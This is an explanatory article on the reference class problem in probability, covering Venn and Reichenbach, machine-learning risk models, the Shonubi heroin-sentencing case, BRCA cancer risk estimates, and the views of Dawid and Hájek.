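# The reference class problem in machine learning predictions, AI forecasts and models' estimates of their own reliability

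## What the reference class problem is

In probability theory, the reference class problem is the difficulty of choosing which group of cases to use when estimating the probability of a single case. People usually base the estimate on how often the outcome occurred among similar cases, such as how many houses of the same type burned down or how many similar patients recovered. The group they use is called the reference class. But every house and every patient belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and one cannot tell from the frequencies alone which group to use. Insurers faced the problem in the nineteenth century. It now also arises in machine learning, where programs use records of past cases to estimate probabilities for new ones, and in forecasts about AI.

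The reference class problem arises in what philosophers call direct inference, or the statistical syllogism: a share p of group R has property A, this case belongs to R, so the probability that this case has A is p. Unlike an ordinary syllogism, this inference can give conflicting answers from true premises. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, no further fact about Socrates can make him immortal. But a case in a group where 80 percent have A may also belong to another group where only 10 percent do, and the same inference then gives a probability of 10 percent.

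The logician John Venn (1866) observed in *The Logic of Chance* that any individual thing belongs to "an indefinite number of different classes of things". He illustrated this with invented survival figures, in which 99 percent of thirty-year-old men live another year, compared with 95 percent of paupers that age and a third of people with tuberculosis. A thirty-year-old pauper with tuberculosis belongs to all three classes, so his chance of reaching thirty-one could be put at 99, 95 or 33 percent, depending on which class is used.

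Venn thought the problem was milder when one class lies inside another, as Suffolk farmers lie inside Englishmen. Members of the narrower class resemble the man more closely, but there are fewer of them, and a frequency means little without large numbers. One therefore chooses the narrowest class that still has enough members for a reliable frequency. Venn found the problem much worse when two classes merely overlap. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten consumptives, and that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, is deciding whether to go. Both figures could be true whether nearly all consumptive English people die in Madeira or nearly all recover there. Most people would base the decision on Smith's consumption and ignore his birthplace. Venn agreed that this was sensible, but pointed out that it relies on medical knowledge that the two figures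 do not contain.

He denied that the figures support any conclusion about Smith as an individual, because they describe long series of people. An insurance office could base its prices on either figure and they would be right in the long run, as long as the mix of customers stayed the same. He added that the mix would soon change once consumptives saw the prices. Whether a probability can apply to a single person is still disputed.

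The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named the problem in 1949, in a passage that Höltgen (2026) quotes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*: "An individual thing or event may be incorporated in many reference classes". He advised taking the narrowest class with reliable statistics, and philosophers have argued about rules for choosing a class ever since.

The reference class problem arises even if we accept that statistics about a group are evidence about its members. Some people object to that premise. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who complained in 1942 that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80 percent chance of doing so. Allport thought the causes in a person's own life fixed that person's future. The epidemiologist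 Bradford Hill had a good reply to this kind of objection: if every patient is unique, then doctors too have no reason to treat one patient in the light of what happened to others. Someone who agrees with Hill still has to decide which past patients to use as evidence about the next one.

### One patient, four rates

A hospital wants to know how likely Alice, a diabetic patient over 70, is to be readmitted within twelve weeks of going home. It has records of 10,000 earlier patients, and these (invented) figures give four answers.

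| Group | Patients | Returned | Rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 0.2 points |
| Over 70 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.3 points |
| Diabetic | 500 | 50 | 10% | 1.3 points |
| Diabetic and over 70 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 22 points |

The standard error measures how much the rate in a sample of that size typically differs from the long-run rate in the same kind of patient. For a rate p among n patients, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the over-70s, that is √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000), or about 0.013.

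The rates for the over-70s and the diabetics differ by ten points because they describe different groups of people. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since each rate is precise to within about a point. A small standard error shows that the hospital knows a group's rate well, but not that the group is the right reference class for Alice.

The last row describes the patients most like Alice, but it is nearly useless for estimating her risk because it contains only four people. With one return among four patients, an exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from under 1 percent to about 81 percent. To bring the standard error down to 1.3 points at a rate of 25 percent, the hospital would need about 1,100 diabetics over 70. A real hospital would have more than four, but it would also know more about Alice than her age and one diagnosis. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide 10,000 patients among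 1,024 possible combinations, an average of about ten patients each. Twenty attributes make over a million combinations, most of which will contain nobody. Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that a class of people identical to Alice in every way is empty. Any usable class must include people who differ from her, and there are many ways to choose which differences to allow.

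Roth and Tolbert define the reference class problem as this situation, in which an individual belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome has a different probability in each. This definition covers Venn's Madeira case but leaves out nested classes, which he thought a milder problem. According to Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, philosophers widely hold that one may draw no inference when two classes conflict and accurate figures for their overlap are missing. Thorn disagrees, and a hospital with a limited number of nurses to send on home visits has a practical reason to disagree as well, since it must rank Alice somewhere.

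### Base rate, calibration and Brier score

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a given reference class. The rate is 5 percent (500/10,000) among all the hospital's patients, 20 percent among those over 70, and 10 percent among diabetics. All three are base rates, so a person who appeals to "the base rate" needs to say which class they mean.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies over a stated set of cases. Under Höltgen's definition, the sum of the predictions should equal the number of events that occurred. Of 100 events with a prediction of 0.6, about 60 should happen. Suppose the hospital predicts a 5 percent chance of return for every patient. Over all 10,000 patients, the predictions add up to 500, and 500 returned, so the predictions are perfectly calibrated even though they don't distinguish between patients. Among the 1,000 patients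 above 70, they add up to 50, but 200 returned. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, uses the definition more common for risk scores, under which a share r of the people who receive score r must have the outcome. The flat 5 percent also meets this definition for the hospital as a whole, but not for patients above 70.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Of the 1,000 people over 70 in the earlier example, 200 returned. Predicting 0.05 for everyone in this group gives a score of (200 × 0.95² + 800 × 0.05²) / 1,000 = 0.1825, while predicting 0.20 gives 0.16. The score therefore rewards a forecaster who uses age. It cannot show which of two forecasts about Alice alone was wiser, because a 20 percent forecast scores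 better than a 10 percent one if she returns and worse if she does not.

Höltgen thinks the reference class problem is no real problem once we consider calibration. Different prediction methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so we can choose one that should be calibrated on the sets we care about. This is right for some purposes. A manager who only wants to know how many beds to keep free can safely use the flat 5 percent. For Alice, it mostly shifts the difficulty to deciding which set matters, since she belongs to all of them.

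### Why a trained model does not escape

A machine-learning model gives one number for Alice without anyone having to name a group. The paper *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) notes that such models predict individual probabilities "as a matter of course", although we can measure only averages over sizeable groups from data. In Roth and Tolbert's view, training a model amounts to finding groupings automatically. They reject the idea that the computer has found the right class or has done without one.

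The grouping begins with the features, the recorded attributes that the model takes as input. The best possible prediction for Alice is the return rate among the patients whom the model cannot tell apart from her. Recht gives the argument in general form, and the Brier score provides a simple case. A model must give the same prediction p to all patients with the same features. If a share q of them returned, their average score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second term depends on the prediction, and it is zero when p = q. If the records leave out age, the model cannot distinguish Alice from diabetics of other ages. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book is Recht's subject, gave a well-known example of a missing feature, in which a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. A table with no entry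 for broken legs would still give him a 90 percent chance of going.

The training population matters just as much, since the rate q comes from people in a particular place and period. If the model were trained at a hospital that sends its patients home sooner, the same features might go with a different rate. The rate can also change over time. Recht reports that medical risk assessments may stay unchanged for decades although they stop working well within a few years. If a model was trained on patients from ten years ago, those patients are the reference class for Alice, and the model's output doesn't show this.

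The fitting method matters too, because it determines how much the outcomes of people unlike Alice count as evidence about her. Of the hospital's 8,504 patients who are neither diabetic nor over 70, 251 returned, or 3 percent. The rate is 20 percent for patients over 70 without diabetes and 10 percent for diabetic patients who are not over 70. Linear regression adds a fixed number of percentage points for each attribute, here 17 for age and 7 for diabetes, which gives Alice 27 percent. Logistic regression multiplies the odds, meaning the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning. In these data, age multiplies them by about eight and diabetes by about three and a half, which gives Alice 47 percent.

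Both methods use the same 10,000 patients and the same two features. Both have a Brier score of 0.0448, compared with 0.0475 for predicting a flat 5 percent. Their scores differ by only about 0.00002 because their predictions differ noticeably for only four people in the records. The overall score is therefore almost unaffected by the choice that matters most to Alice. Her number comes mainly from data on old people without diabetes and younger people with it, plus a rule for combining the two risks, and four patients are too few to test that rule.

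More records would settle this case, but in a model with hundreds of features, many combinations of features will have few records. Larger models do not obviously help. Roth and Tolbert point out that equally accurate neural networks often disagree about the same people, which counts against the suggestion that such networks avoid the problem because they can learn from very many features without overfitting (mistaking accidents of the data for patterns).

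### Where the problem arises for AI

Predictions about people are the oldest case, and prisons, courts and insurers use models like the hospital's. Forecasts of AI raise the same problem with far less data. Anyone who uses the historical record to estimate the chance of human-level AI by some date must decide which past inventions or research programmes resemble it, and there are few candidates and no agreed list. The problem also arises when an AI system estimates its own reliability. Suppose a coding agent, a program that carries out software tasks by itself, puts its chance of finishing a job at 80 percent. That figure might match its success rate over all the tasks it has attempted but be far too high for long tasks or tasks in an unfamiliar programming language. For a newly released model, there may be hardly any record except that of its predecessors, and it is uncertain whether they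 belong in the same class.

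## A drug smuggler's sentence: rules for choosing the class

Philosophers and lawyers often test rules for choosing a reference class on the case of Charles Shonubi, a toll collector on New York's George Washington Bridge. On 10 December 1991 he landed at JFK airport on a journey from Lagos, carrying 103 balloons in his digestive tract that contained 427.4 grams of heroin. A jury convicted him of importing it.

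He had probably smuggled heroin before. His employer's attendance records showed absences for eight trips to Nigeria in fifteen months, while his passport recorded only five. He earned $12,000 a year, and each ticket cost at least $900. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, concluded that the defendant had smuggled heroin on seven earlier trips, and the appeal judges agreed. But nobody had weighed that heroin, and federal guidelines based the sentence on the total weight, including drugs for which a defendant had never been charged. For a first offender, the range was 78 to 97 months in prison for 427.4 grams and at least 151 months for three kilograms.

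### Seven loads that nobody weighed

In 1992 Judge Weinstein took the 427.4 grams from one of Shonubi's smuggling trips, multiplied it by eight trips to get 3,419.2 grams, and sentenced him to 151 months. The reference class was Shonubi's own trips, and the amount was known for only one of them. In *United States v. Shonubi*, Cardamone (1993) wrote for the appeal court that there had been eight smuggling trips but that the amounts were speculation, since nothing proved that Shonubi had carried the same load each time. The court wanted "specific evidence", such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

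Weinstein then held a long hearing. He obtained the weights of heroin seized from 117 other Nigerian balloon swallowers, all arrested at JFK during the period of Shonubi's eight trips. Their average load was 432.1 grams. The government's expert, David Boyum, had a computer draw seven of these loads at random and add them up, 100,000 times. He concluded that Shonubi's seven earlier loads had a 75 percent chance of totaling more than 2,712.6 grams. They were 99 percent likely to total at least 2,090.2 grams, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*. With the last load added, the total was probably above three kilograms.

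A panel of experts appointed by the court used the same records and reached a much lower estimate. One of them, David Schum, put a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons, thought about swallowing them, and decided that couriers must need practice. (Newman (1997) noted in *United States v. Shonubi*, the ruling on the second appeal, that there was no sign Schum had swallowed any.) Schum therefore assumed that Shonubi's loads rose from the lightest of the 117 loads on his first trip to 427.4 grams on his last.

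| How one estimates the seven earlier loads | Total for eight trips | Base offence level |
|---|---|---|
| Each equal to his own last load | 3,419 g | 34 |
| Each equal to the average of the 117 couriers | 3,452 g | 34 |
| Rising evenly from the lightest of the 117 loads to his own | 1,930 g | 32 |
| Rising more slowly between the same two loads | 1,479 g | 32 |
| Each equal to what toll collectors usually carry, presumably nothing | 427 g | 28 |

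*Is it a crime to belong to a reference class* (Colyvan, Regan and Ferson, 2001) contains the toll collector example. Shonubi belonged to that class as well as to the class of couriers, so a court needs a reason to use the couriers' records. Nobody thinks toll collectors are the right comparison, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes them and also settles harder choices, such as the one between 3,452 and 1,479 grams. Both figures come from the same 117 people, but Boyum compared Shonubi's earlier trips with couriers' trips in general, and Schum compared them with beginners' trips.

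Weinstein settled on a total between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. With two levels added for lying under oath, the sentence again came to 151 months, and the appeal court again rejected it. Newman allowed that the records of 117 other couriers "arguably provided some basis for an estimate", but the court had asked for evidence of what Shonubi himself had done. It wanted better proof than sentencing usually requires, partly as a matter of policy, because the guidelines punished uncharged drugs exactly as severely as drugs in a conviction.

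Weinstein had pointed out that the figure of 427.4 grams was itself an estimate, since a chemist had weighed the heroin in four balloons and scaled the result up to all 103. Newman replied that Shonubi had not objected to that estimate, and that it was based on his own balloons. He also cited a statistician's point that the chemist had picked the four at random; the 117 couriers were not a random sample.

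Shonubi finally received 97 months, based on the 427.4 grams and the perjury. Weinstein (1997), in *United States v. Shonubi*, called the result just and the reasoning dubious. The federal rules treat evidence as relevant if it makes a fact any more or less probable, and they contain no special category of "specific" evidence. Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, defends requiring specific evidence as a political decision that reflects the value of personal autonomy, not as a scientific claim about statistics. Kotsoglou's account seems the best reading of what the court did. The court refused to lengthen a sentence because of other people's records, so it did not have to decide which class would give the best estimate of the amount of heroin, and it never found a better class than the 117 couriers.

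### The rules of Reichenbach, Kyburg and Salmon

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. The 117 couriers seem to fit that rule, because they are a much narrower class than smugglers in general and there are enough of them for a stable average. Boyum's figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 160 grams for single loads, so the mean of 117 loads has a standard error of about 15 grams.

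The class of 117 couriers could be narrowed further, to those of Shonubi's age or those who had changed planes in Amsterdam as he did. If nine remained, the standard error would be about 53 grams a trip, or some 370 grams over seven trips. Reichenbach did not say whether that is reliable enough. The philosopher Alan Hájek thinks the notion of reliability is vague. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, answers that for prediction, information is reliable to the extent that it leads to accurate predictions. That definition is sensible, but it is hard to apply here because nobody will ever weigh the seven loads to check a prediction.

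It may also be unclear which class is narrower. Nigerian couriers at all airports and couriers of all nationalities at JFK are both narrower classes than couriers in general, but neither contains the other. Counting attributes does not help, because each class adds one.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg developed a rule for choosing between conflicting reference classes. He gave each class a range of frequencies instead of a single figure, and counted two classes as conflicting when neither range lies inside the other. If one of the conflicting classes is part of the other, we drop the larger class. If neither is part of the other, then in the later version of his theory we keep both, and the answer is a range wide enough to cover both of their ranges.

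Suppose the question is whether Shonubi carried more than 414.5 grams on a given earlier trip. Half of the 117 couriers carried more than that, since it was their median load, and the 95 percent confidence interval is 41 to 59 percent. Among toll collectors taking a flight, the share is presumably about zero. The two classes overlap without either containing the other, so the rule gives a probability between 0 and 59 percent. That range is of little use to a judge who must decide whether something is more likely than not. Good data on toll collectors who swallow heroin would resolve the conflict, because that class lies inside both, but Shonubi is its only known member.

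Kyburg recognised that his rule needs a restricted list of eligible classes. Much then depends on which classes are on the list, and excluding toll collectors requires a reason.

Wesley Salmon calls an attribute C statistically relevant to an outcome B within a class A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). His rule is to divide a class by every attribute that we know to be relevant and by no others. This produces a homogeneous class, one in which no further split changes the frequency, and Salmon advises using the broadest such class. Colyvan, Regan and Ferson adapt this to quantities, calling a class homogeneous if adding another attribute would not much change the predicted amount.

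On this test, Shonubi's day job is irrelevant if couriers who work as toll collectors carry the same amounts of drugs as other couriers. Almost everyone will believe that they do, but the 117 records did not establish it. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts that the judgment rested on "a reasonable prior belief", and says that a court should examine such beliefs as it does other evidence, for instance by cross-examination.

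Even with good records, we must decide how large a difference counts. Suppose we split the 117 couriers in half by something irrelevant, such as the alphabetical order of their surnames. The two averages will often differ by 20 or 30 grams by chance. If every difference counted, we would keep splitting until each class held one courier. Roth and Tolbert add that strict homogeneity covers every possible way of dividing the class, so no finite amount of data could confirm it.

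A worse problem for the Shonubi estimate is that some attributes are the same for every courier in the records. Customs had caught all 117 on the recorded trip, whereas Shonubi had got through seven times. If heavier loads make a courier more likely to be caught, then the loads that got through were lighter, and the average of 432.1 grams is too high for them. Weinstein considered this, and sent his fellow judges a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they believed couriers with more heroin were more likely to be caught. He had to ask for opinions because no way of dividing the 117 could show whether this was true.

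### Treating classes as competing models

In *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence* (2007), Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue from problems like these that formal models are of limited use in explaining what a piece of evidence is worth. The worth changes with the reference class, and nothing in the natural world marks one class as correct. In one of their examples, a California murder case, an FBI analyst put the chance that an unrelated Hispanic person would share the defendant's DNA profile at about 1 in 250,000. The appeal court objected that nobody knew whether the murderer was Hispanic. If the choice of population is a matter of judgment, the number is less precise than it looks.

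Dale Nance replied to them in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007). He denied that people who use such models had ever assumed that there is a uniquely correct class and that it can be selected without judgment. This clears the modellers of a naive mistake, but a jury that hears two experts use different classes still has to choose a class.

The legal scholar Edward Cheng argues in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009) that choosing a reference class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model, for which statisticians already have methods. A class that is too broad misses real differences between cases, as an overly simple model does, while one that is too narrow lets chance features of a few cases distort the estimate, as in overfitting.

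Cheng's example is a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers will want to compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, which makes her background risk look low. The defence will point out that she smokes. Cheng would turn each side's class into a model, score both on the data, and use the class with the better score.

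The usual score is Akaike's information criterion, AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of quantities estimated from the data and L is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the fitted model. Lower scores are better. Each additional quantity adds two points, so including it improves the score only if the better fit lowers the score by more than two.

Suppose we split the 117 couriers into two equal groups and use a separate average for each, instead of one average for all. If loads follow a bell curve around their averages, the extra average justifies its two-point penalty only if it reduces the total squared error by more than about 1.7 percent. With a standard deviation of 160 grams, the two averages must be at least 42 grams apart. This improves on Salmon's rule, which left open how large a difference counts.

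The class of toll collectors poses no problem either, provided that someone gathers data on both toll collectors and couriers. Knowing whether a passenger is a courier would greatly improve predictions of how much heroin they carry, but knowing whether they collect tolls would add almost nothing.

Cheng therefore answers Allen and Pardo that the choice need not be left to intuition. He thinks it may be impossible to find the best class, but a court only has to decide which of the two sides has proposed the better one, and the score is enough for that.

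Akaike's criterion doesn't settle the choice on its own, because statisticians have other criteria that can give different answers. The Bayesian information criterion, a common alternative, adds a penalty of ln n points for each quantity in the model, where n is the number of cases. For 117 couriers the penalty is 4.8 points instead of two, so the averages must be 64 grams apart to justify the split. A difference of 50 grams would be enough under Akaike's criterion but not under the Bayesian one. Franklin calls Cheng's choice respectable but "arguably not well grounded in theory", and describes rival methods that judge a model by its smoothness rather than by the number of quantities in it.

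Lawyers could also exploit the criterion. An attribute unrelated to the load will pass Akaike's test by luck about 16 percent of the time. A lawyer who tries twenty such attributes can expect about three to pass, and will use the one that most helps the case. Cheng worries about this kind of manipulation, and his method would restrain it better if each side had to disclose every class it had tried.

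Neither criterion could have settled the main dispute about Shonubi. Boyum's flat average and Schum's learning curve differ by well over a kilogram, and choosing between them requires knowing how couriers' loads change from one trip to the next. The records contained only one load for each courier, the one customs had seized, so comparing how well the two models fit the data would not help.

Franklin prefers to first find every feature that correlates with the outcome, then use the class of cases that match the new case on all of them. For Shonubi, this gives Nigerian drug couriers at JFK in the relevant period, the class Weinstein used. The method works as long as that class has enough members. To show what happens otherwise, Franklin imagines a world where 99 percent of Texans and 1 percent of philosophers are millionaires. Jones is a Texan philosopher, and nobody has figures for Texan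 philosophers. Franklin says this problem "unfortunately is unsolved", and that lawyers in such a case may be reduced to arguing about whether being Texan or being a philosopher matters more to wealth.

A reference class can also be unfair, which no measure of fit addresses. The class of 117 was defined partly by nationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Christian Dahlman proposes that courts ask whether a reference class puts its members at an unfair disadvantage. A court might find that Nigerian couriers carry more drugs than others and still refuse to give a man a longer sentence because he is Nigerian.

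### Whether neural networks can meet all the demands at once

Oliver Buchholz thinks the methods of Cheng and Franklin work well enough when only a handful of attributes matter, as in Shonubi's case, but fail when thousands do. In genetics, for instance, researchers may have far more measurements for each patient than they have patients. A classical model that uses all the relevant measurements will overfit, so its predictions are unreliable. Using only a few measurements avoids overfitting, but the model then ignores attributes that matter, so its reference class is neither narrow nor homogeneous.

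Buchholz argues that deep neural networks can sometimes escape this trade-off. These are programs that pass data through many layers of simple units and learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. When the data contain many features, each prediction draws on a detailed description of the case, which corresponds to a narrow class. When they also contain many cases, the information is reliable. Some networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well, although statisticians long expected models that flexible to overfit and so predict badly. Buchholz connects this success with homogeneity, which is plausible because a network that divided cases by irrelevant attributes ought to do badly on new ones.

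Buchholz claims only that a network can give a well-justified answer when data are plentiful, not that it finds the provably correct class. A network would be no help with data on just 117 couriers. He also relies on the standard assumption that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, but deciding that they do is a large part of choosing a reference class. For example, a network trained on a million arrested couriers would have no data on couriers who weren't caught.

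The demands for narrowness, reliability and homogeneity were supposed to lead to one class, and so to one answer for each person. Roth and Tolbert object that equally accurate networks often disagree about the same people. If two networks meet the three demands equally well but give Alice different answers, something else must decide between the answers.

How much this damages Buchholz's argument depends on how accurate the networks are. Two networks that give yes-or-no predictions can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so if they have the same error rate, they disagree in at most twice that share of cases. If each misclassifies 1 percent of photographs, they disagree about at most 2 percent, so it hardly matters which one we use and Buchholz's argument largely holds. But if each is wrong about 30 percent of the prisoners whose behaviour it predicts, they could disagree about as many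 as 60 percent, and their equal accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Predictions about people often have high error rates, since much of what will happen to a person is not in any record.

Buchholz and his critics are also discussing somewhat different things. He limits his argument to predictions of outcomes and amounts, such as whether a man will be alive in fifteen years, which we can eventually compare with what happened. Roth and Tolbert are concerned with probabilities for individuals, which a single outcome cannot confirm or refute, as with Alice's readmission.

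## An 87 percent risk of breast cancer: what a probability for one person means

Doctors also give probabilities for individuals, and patients make serious decisions based on them. In May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie announced in the New York Times that she had had both breasts removed as a precaution. She was 37 and did not have cancer, but she carried a harmful mutation in BRCA1, a gene that helps cells repair damaged DNA. *Angelina Jolie Reveals She Had Double Mastectomy to Prevent Breast Cancer* (Messer, 2013) quotes her as writing that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent and her risk of ovarian cancer at 50 percent. She added that the risk differs from woman to woman. The operation lowered her risk of breast cancer to below 5 percent, according to DW's *Jolie has double mastectomy* (2013).

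In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) thinks the 87 percent came from the website of Myriad Genetics, which tests for such mutations. According to the site, people with a mutation in BRCA1 or a related gene, BRCA2, had risks of "up to 87%" of developing breast cancer by age 70. That is a frequency in a group. Dawid asks whether Jolie, or her doctors, were right to treat it as her own individual risk.

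### Which carriers?

Even someone who uses a group's frequency has to decide which carriers to count. Published estimates of a BRCA1 carrier's risk by age 70 ranged from 40 to 87 percent, so "up to 87 percent" gives only the top of the range. Scientific American's *Angelina Jolie and the One Percent* gives the average carrier's risk as 65 percent.

Much of the spread comes from how researchers found the women. Geneticists chose some families because many members had cancer, and estimates from those families may be too high for other carriers. Estimates from surveys of the general population may be too low. *Cancer risk estimates for BRCA1 mutation carriers* (2002) gives this as a reason clinics found it hard to advise patients.

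*Influence of family history on penetrance of hereditary cancers* (Jackson and colleagues, 2023) reports on 230 women with harmful BRCA1 variants in UK Biobank, a collection of health data from British volunteers. Of these women, 78 had a parent, sibling or child with breast cancer and 152 did not. Carriers with an affected relative had a significantly higher risk. The team's later *Response to Penetrance estimates of hereditary cancers in a population setting* reports that 33.9 percent of BRCA1 carriers old enough to be counted had developed cancer by age 60.

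Jackson's team was replying to Manchanda, Evans and colleagues, who argued in *Penetrance estimates of hereditary cancers in a population setting* (2024) that the average carrier's risk is high enough to justify treatment even without a family history. The critics also preferred a larger study. Jackson's team answered that the larger study had recruited mainly through cancer genetics clinics, so its figures suit families who would qualify for a test but are probably too high for carriers found through a general survey. Each side can therefore be right about a different group of carriers.

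Jolie had lost her mother, grandmother and aunt to cancer (Fred Hutch, 2015), so she resembled the clinic families more than the volunteers. She had also reached 37 without breast cancer, whereas a risk "by age 70" includes cancers before 37. If 10 percent of carriers develop the disease before 37, then for a carrier still free of it at that age, a risk of 87 percent by age 70 becomes (87 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 86 percent, and a risk of 65 percent becomes about 61 percent.

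The same thing happens with other diseases. The physician Ralph Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, points out that valid medical models based on different risk factors can give one patient very different risks. He rejects the common assumption that one of these estimates must be the patient's true risk.

### From groups to individuals, and back

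Dawid examines two ways to connect an individual's risk with group frequencies. One can start from a group's frequency and ask when it applies to a member, or start from forecasts about individuals and judge them by how often the predicted events happen in groups.

What it takes to apply a group's frequency to one member depends on what probability means. If probability is frequency, Jolie and the other carriers must be alike in every relevant respect, as tosses of the same coin are. If probability is a personal degree of belief, a weaker condition called exchangeability is enough. A doctor's beliefs about a series of patients are exchangeable if the order of the outcomes makes no difference to their probability, so that "ill, well, well" is as probable as "well, well, ill". The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that anyone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless series must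 expect the frequency to settle to some limit. If they learn that limit, they should use it as the probability for each case.

A doctor who knows only that Jolie is a carrier can therefore use the frequency of breast cancer among carriers as her probability, even though carriers differ in many ways. Once the doctor learns about her mother, the doctor's beliefs about Jolie and the other carriers are no longer exchangeable, and the argument no longer applies.

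The same event can also be exchangeable with two different sets of events. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to sit a statistics exam. Suppose Karl fails 10 percent of his exams and 60 percent of students fail statistics. Someone who has no reason to distinguish statistics from Karl's other exams will put his risk of failing at 10 percent, and someone who has no reason to distinguish Karl from the other students will put it at 60 percent. Each is right given what they know. A person who knows both figures has to combine Karl's ability with the difficulty of the exam, and Dawid says the way to do this is far from obvious.

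Dawid thinks Karl's true risk of failing his statistics exam is not the long-run rate at which he would fail if he could resit it indefinitely, because each result may change Karl's confidence and so his later results. He models this with an urn containing one red ball for a pass and one green ball for a fail. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The draws are exchangeable: red, red, green has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and red, green, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The share of green balls drawn will settle to a limit, but at the start that limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and early luck largely determines it. It would be odd to call that limit Karl's risk on his first attempt, when the sensible figure is one half. Dawid sees the same difficulty with criminal records, since committing one offence may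 make another more likely.

Dawid criticises a 2007 attempt by the psychologist Stephen Hart and colleagues to express the gap between group and individual as a wide margin of error. In their example, a player wins a card game unless the dealer turns up a diamond. They calculated that the player's chance of winning a single deal was 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 12 to 99 percent. But the success rate on one deal can only be 0 or 100 percent, and the 75 percent already expresses the uncertainty about which it will be.

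Dawid defines a "deep" risk as the value at which the frequency would stabilise as we matched people on more and more characteristics. He finds little evidence that such a value exists. Evidence would be hard to gather, because the groups of matching people soon become as small as Alice's.

He therefore tries the opposite route, using the example of a weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain every day. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always announces 50 percent is calibrated overall. But if wet and dry days alternate, this forecaster fails when we check only every second day. A stricter test requires the average forecast to match the frequency of rain on every subset of days that one could pick out in advance from the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days.

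Dawid proved in 1982 that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass all these tests, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the series goes on. Surprisingly, the results in groups almost determine the forecasts for individuals, even though nobody has chosen a reference class. In a simple case, if the forecaster knows only which of nine categories a prisoner falls into on a violence scale, the forecasts pass only if each prisoner gets the actual reoffending rate of his category.

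The theorem concerns an infinite series of forecasts. One could change the forecasts for any finite number of people without failing a test, so the theorem does not fix a number for Jolie. It also does not provide a way to make the forecasts, and no method is guaranteed to pass the tests whatever happens. The theorem does not determine what information to use either, so the problem of choosing a reference class becomes the problem of choosing what to take into account. For example, among women whose forecast is 40 percent on basic information, better-informed forecasts might range from 5 to 90 percent, as long as they average 40.

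Dawid advises forecasters to use everything they know about a person to set the odds at which they would bet, and then let others check their record of such forecasts. He says those checking should not ask how close the forecasts came to people's objective risks, because "there are no such things!" More detail makes forecasts more informative but harder to calibrate, so for parole decisions he would let the law limit forecasters to a few characteristics. That trade-off is reasonable for a parole board, but a patient deciding about her own body has less reason to ignore what she knows.

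### Hájek's two problems

Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects rival accounts of probability as well as the one that defines it as frequency.

On the propensity account, probability is a physical tendency, such as a loaded die's tendency to land on six. But a tendency usually depends on conditions, and we can describe Jolie's conditions as those of a carrier, or of a carrier aged 37 whose mother had cancer. These descriptions can give different propensities. On the logical account, probability is the degree to which evidence supports a statement, so it changes with the evidence we include, just as a frequency changes with the reference class.

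Subjective accounts treat probability as degree of belief. The most permissive version requires only that a person's beliefs obey the laws of probability. It has no reference class problem, but it allows someone to be 99 percent sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as they are 1 percent sure that it won't. If we also require beliefs to respect observed frequencies, we have to say which reference class those frequencies should come from.

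Hájek accepts that some versions of these accounts avoid the reference class problem. One such version is simply the claim that every single event has its own chance. He calls these versions "no-theory" theories because they do not explain why anyone should let a probability guide their actions. The objection is strong in medicine, where the whole purpose of the probability is to guide action.

He then separates two problems that people often treat as one. The metaphysical problem is which of the many probabilities is the true one, and the epistemological problem is which one a person should use in reasoning and deciding.

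Hájek answers the metaphysical problem by arguing that an event has probabilities relative to different conditions, none of which is "the" probability of the event. Textbooks usually begin with unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B as P(A and B)/P(B). Hájek instead treats conditional probability as basic. For example, the probability that a fair coin lands heads given that it is tossed is one half, even if nobody can put a probability on its being tossed. A woman's risk can then be 65 percent given that she is a carrier and 87 percent given that she is a carrier from a family with many cancers, much as a passenger can be at rest relative to a train and moving relative to the ground.

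Hájek suggested that frequentists could give the probability that John Smith will reach 61, given that he is a consumptive Englishman of 50. Höltgen objects that this condition may still not determine a single probability, since two mortality tables for such men may differ. The objection is fair when applied to estimates, but someone who believes the class has a definite frequency can reply that at least one of the tables is wrong.

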